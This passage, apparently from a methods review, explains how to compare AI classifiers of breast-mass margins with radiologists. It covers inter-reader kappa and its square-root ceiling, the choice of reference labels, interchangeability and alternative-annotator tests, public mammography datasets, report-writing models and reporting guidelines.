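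Suppose there are two margin terms, each correct for half of the masses. Every reader is right with probability r, is equally likely to err on either term, and makes mistakes independently of the other readers. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between readers = r² + (1 − r)²

Chance agreement is 0.5, so the kappa between readers simplifies to (2r − 1)². A perfect classifier agrees with a reader whenever the reader is right, which happens with probability r, so its kappa with that reader is (r − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2r − 1. This is the square root of the kappa between readers.

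| Kappa between readers | Accuracy of each reader | Kappa between a perfect classifier and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 82% | 0.63 |
| 0.48 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.65 | 90% | 0.81 |

If a classifier is right with probability c, and its mistakes are also independent, its kappa with a reader who is right with probability r is (2c − 1)(2r − 1). When c equals r, this is the kappa between two readers. A classifier more accurate than a single reader should therefore have a higher kappa with each reader than the readers have with each other. For example, if readers have a kappa of 0.48 with each other, a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time should have a kappa of 0.55 with each of them.

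A network can outperform the experts who labeled its training data more easily than Wetstein and colleagues thought, because the experts' random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. But the network can also learn the experts' shared habits along with the correct rule, since those don't cancel out.

The square-root limit also holds for longer lists of terms. *TripScore* (2025), a study of trip-planning software, gives formulas for any number of categories when every wrong category is equally likely. If the categories are also equally common, the formulas again give a perfect classifier a kappa equal to the square root of the kappa between readers. With five margin terms and a kappa of 0.48 between readers, each reader would be right about 75 percent of the time.

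The same relationship has been known for much longer for numerical ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses it to distinguish two benchmarks: how well a typical person's ratings match the consensus of the other raters, and how well an ideal model with no human error could match the average rating. A margin classifier that exceeds the kappa between readers has passed a benchmark of the first kind, which can be far lower than the second.

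### When the limit does not hold

The assumption that readers make mistakes independently is doubtful for margins. Some edges are hard for everyone, and readers with the same training may misjudge them in the same way. In an extreme case, two readers make the same mistakes on 10 of 100 masses and are right about the rest. Their kappa with each other is 1, but a perfect classifier would have a kappa of only about 0.80 with either of them. A classifier can therefore agree with readers less than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are.

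A classifier that has learned the habits of the radiologist it is scored against can also score above the square-root limit, because the two make some of the same mistakes. A score above the limit is therefore a reason to check the comparison before crediting the classifier. IAIA-BL's 0.74 is above the limit of 0.69 implied by the lowest human value its developers cited, but below the limits implied by the others.

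*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) builds this check into a method for evaluating programs that recognize emotions in text. If a program makes clearly fewer errors than the estimated minimum, the method treats the result as a warning that the estimate may be wrong, that test labels may have leaked into the training data, or that the researchers may have scored the program and calculated the minimum in different ways. For margins, one would also check whether the human figure came from harder masses or a longer list of terms.

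The limit can be quite uncertain when there are few readers. Inoshita estimated the share of one emotion classifier's errors that no program could avoid, using data with only about 3.4 labels per text. The estimates ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method of calculation. In a margin study, if kappa between readers could plausibly range from 0.36 to 0.60, the limit could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.77.

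*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a related result that does not require equally common terms. It uses the percentage of cases on which readers agree, uncorrected for chance. If a reader is at least as likely to be right when a colleague is right as when the colleague is wrong, the average accuracy of a large group of readers is at most about the square root of their average agreement. Radiologists in such a group who agree on 58 percent of masses would be right at most about 76 percent of the time. For three readers with the same agreement, the proven limit is 85 percent.

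Xu and colleagues also proved that a classifier's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference labels if, on masses with a wrong reference label, the classifier is more likely to choose the right term than any particular wrong one. In that case, a classifier whose agreement with the reference labels is higher than the readers' maximum accuracy must be more accurate than the average reader.

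This could in principle show that a classifier is better than radiologists even though nobody knows the correct terms. But a classifier that learned from the radiologist who labeled the test masses may not meet the condition, because it tends to give the same wrong terms as that radiologist. The condition is more plausible if other radiologists label the test masses.

### Choosing the reference label

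To report a single score, researchers need one reference label for each mass. The simplest choice is one annotator's label, but the square-root limit then applies even to a perfect classifier's score, and the classifier may have learned that annotator's habits.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single reader if the readers make different mistakes. Under the two-term model above, readers with a kappa of 0.48 between them are each right about 85 percent of the time, and the majority of three is right about 94 percent. A perfect classifier's kappa would rise from 0.69 against one reader to 0.87 against the majority.

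But a majority vote gives an unfair advantage to any reader who took part in it. In the same model, each of the three readers has a kappa of 0.74 with the majority, while an equally accurate classifier has a kappa of 0.60 because its labels didn't count toward the majority. Researchers can remove the advantage by comparing each reader with the other readers' labels, and the classifier with those same labels.

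There may also be no majority, because three radiologists can call the same margin circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated. Wetstein and colleagues chose the middle grade when all three observers differed, but margin terms have no natural middle. Numerical measurements avoid this problem because they have a median. *Automated spinopelvic measurements on radiographs with artificial intelligence* used the median of six readers so that no single reader could set the reference value.

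The choice of reference can change which classifier looks better. In an example from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), one classifier is as accurate as a human rater on both positive and negative cases, while another is better than the rater on positive cases and worse on negative ones. The first scores higher against a single rater's labels, but the second scores higher against those of a panel of three. The differences are tiny, but researchers should choose the reference before they see the results.

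Readers can also discuss difficult cases until they agree on a label, which can uncover problems that a vote would hide. In the tumor-grading study, the observers met to review ten lesions whose grades, from the observers and the network, included both 1 and 3. Two turned out to be loose fragments of tissue, and five were possibly not ductal carcinoma in situ. Researchers should still keep the labels from before the discussion, because kappa between readers has to be calculated from them.

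A biopsy result is the most objective reference, but it shows only whether a mass is cancer, not whether its margin is indistinct or circumscribed. Most indistinct masses are benign, so a benign result does not mean "indistinct" was the wrong term.

In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues, 2015), one observer described the same 264 solid breast masses three times, and a program used each set of descriptions to estimate the chance of cancer. Kappa for margin was 0.95 between the first two readings but 0.56 when either was compared with the third. The area under the ROC curve, measured against biopsy results, stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, and the differences were not statistically significant.

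The researchers retrained the program on each set of descriptions, so it could adjust to changes in how the observer used the terms. That makes the stable result less surprising. It also shows why accuracy against biopsy can't validate a margin classifier, since the accuracy hardly changed even though many of the margin terms did.

### Testing interchangeability

A high kappa between a classifier and radiologists doesn't show what would happen if the classifier replaced a radiologist. Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, proposed a direct test of this for new imaging methods. In one example, a semiautomated method of measuring the aortic valve agreed with manual measurements 87.6 percent of the time, but using it interchangeably with an expert's measurements would have made disagreements 1.7 to 12.2 percent more frequent.

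Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) calculated the individual equivalence index in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*. They took the rate at which two readers agreed when both used the standard set of MRI images, and subtracted the rate when one of the two used a simplified set. To estimate the index's uncertainty, they recalculated it for 1,000 random samples of the patients. They also adjusted for having several vertebrae from each patient, and a margin study would need a similar adjustment if it included several views of the same mass.

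Suppose two radiologists agree on the margins of 60 percent of masses on average, and a margin classifier agrees with a radiologist on 57 percent. The index is then 3 percentage points. If its 95 percent interval runs from −2 to 8, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 5 points more disagreement, they could not conclude that the classifier is interchangeable with a radiologist, because the interval extends above 5.

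Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend the method when no reference standard exists, as is usual for margins. They insist that researchers set the acceptable difference in advance and include enough cases to detect it. They compare the kinds of disagreement as well as how often it happens. A classifier would not be interchangeable with radiologists if it called spiculated masses circumscribed, even if it disagreed with them no more often than they disagreed with each other.

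They also require the new method to provide every type of information that the old one does. A classifier without the term "obscured" fails this condition, however well it uses the other terms.

*Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used an equivalence index to compare a program with three physicians who estimated children's skeletal age from X-rays. No published study seems to have applied such an index to a classifier of mass margins.

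### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a similar test for language models that label data in place of people. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and the omitted annotator match the remaining ones.

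Suppose radiologist A calls a mass circumscribed, while radiologists B and C and the classifier call it indistinct. When A is left out, the classifier matches both remaining radiologists and A matches neither, so only the classifier gets a success. When B or C is left out, that radiologist and the classifier each match one of the two remaining radiologists, so both get a success.

For each omitted annotator, researchers calculate how often the model did at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the model. A statistical test then compares the two rates, allowing the model to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators.

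The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts. With enough cases, a classifier could win the comparison even if it did at least as well as the radiologist on only 70 percent of masses, while the radiologist did at least as well as the classifier on 85 percent. That allowance may be reasonable for labeling research data, but it seems generous for a tool that could affect biopsy decisions.

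Under this test, the best possible model always predicts the majority label, so a classifier would lose points for being right when most radiologists were wrong. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model may pass because the human annotators are weak, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

One of their ten datasets is fairly similar to the breast mass problem. Six trained annotators scored images of skin lesions for five features associated with melanoma. The models passed on color features, such as a bluish glow, but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are far behind current ones, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do now, but it shows why a model should have to pass separately for each feature.

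### A test for changing groups of readers

In practice, different radiologists read different patients' mammograms. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation. Each case needs at least three human labels, but the same people don't have to label every case.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and picks, for example, three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label to make a mixed panel. For each panel, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is closely related to Fleiss's kappa. By default, the mixed panel may have at most 10 percent more disagreement than the human panel, where disagreement is 1 minus alpha.

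If radiologists had an alpha of 0.48, the mixed panel would need at least about 0.43. Two of the three pairs in the mixed panel include the classifier, so its agreement with a radiologist would need to be roughly 0.40. In practice it would have to be higher, because the test also requires statistical confidence that the loss is within the allowance.

In trials with 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompting method for each. About 100 cases were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that the human labels have too little in common for a model to match. All the published kappas for mammographic margins are well above 0.2, except the unstable values from Colombia.

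None of these tests removes the advantage of having learned from the same radiologists' labels.

### Margin labels in public datasets

Researchers can't run these tests on the best-known public mammogram collections, because they lack several independent margin labels for each mass. CBIS-DDSM, a revised version of an American collection of scanned films, includes margin terms but has only one description per mass, so researchers can't use it to measure how well radiologists agreed. Some descriptions also combine terms, such as "circumscribed" and "obscured," and researchers have to decide how to score a classifier that gives only one of them.

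INbreast, a Portuguese collection of 410 images, provides detailed outlines of masses but no separate margin term for each. One specialist annotated the images, a second checked the annotations, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This process catches mistakes but does not produce two independent sets of labels.

VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam, is much larger. *MammoWise* (Jahangir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 20,000 images from 5,000 patients, with labels for breast density, BI-RADS category and findings such as masses and calcifications. Two radiologists independently read each examination, and a third settled their disagreements, but the labels don't include margin, so the double reading can't serve as a benchmark for it.

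Another collection, DMID, pairs 510 images from India with radiologists' written reports. The reports can mention margins, but each image has only one report, so there is again no second reading to compare.

### Models that write mammography reports

The newest programs that describe mammograms combine image recognition with a language model to write reports. In principle, they can classify a mass's margin without special training on margin labels, but their evaluations have mostly measured other abilities.

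Sung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AMRG*, adapted a medical model called MedGemma to write reports, using 407 cases from DMID for training and 52 for testing. They scored each report mainly by how many words and phrases it shared with the radiologist's version. The best-scoring model's BI-RADS category matched the radiologist's in 56 percent of test cases. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that BI-RADS categories are partly subjective, but they don't report how often radiologists agree with each other, so it is unclear whether 56 percent is high or low.

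Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a report describes a margin correctly. Suppose the radiologist writes "irregular high-density mass with spiculated margins in the upper outer quadrant of the left breast," and the program writes the same sentence with "circumscribed" instead of "spiculated." The sentences share 14 of 15 words, an overlap score of 0.93, but the program has missed a strong sign of cancer. Sung and colleagues also found that one model they compared, Qwen2.5-VL, wrote fluent reports but often left out details such as the margin.

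Jahangir and colleagues tested three models on DMID and VinDr-Mammo. VinDr-Mammo has no written reports, so they created reference reports from its labels. These reports listed where each mass or other finding was, so a model could match one perfectly without mentioning a margin. After further training, MedGemma reached 75 percent BI-RADS accuracy on VinDr-Mammo.

*Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to check the reports for clinically important errors, such as naming the wrong breast. This is a better score than word overlap, which misses such errors. It could catch a wrong margin term, but the result still depends on a single radiologist's report being correct.

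None of the three evaluations appears to include agreement between radiologists on margins. To measure it, researchers could have several radiologists describe a sample of the test masses, extract the margin terms from the models' reports, and compare all the labels in the same way. They would also need a rule for reports that don't mention a margin. Leaving those masses out could raise a model's kappa if the model tends to omit the margin when it is difficult to classify.

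### Reporting guidelines

Existing guidelines already cover much of the necessary information. Under the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), updated in 2024, researchers should define their reference standard and explain why they chose it. They should also report who annotated the images, what qualifications the annotators had, and how much they differed from one another and from their own earlier readings. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, published in 2011, cover how researchers chose the readers and cases, whether the readings were independent, and how uncertain the results are. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and is more relevant when the reference is a biopsy result than when it is a margin term.

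A paper could provide all of this and still take its human benchmark from another study. For a fair comparison, it must also state whether the test readers had labeled any training data, whether they saw the same images as the classifier, and how many masses the researchers excluded for each margin term.

Calderon and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the individual human labels. For margins, this would mean a table with one row per mass, a column for each radiologist, and a column for the classifier. Other researchers could then calculate kappa for each term, merge "microlobulated" with "indistinct" to match the 2025 list, or replace each radiologist with the classifier in turn.
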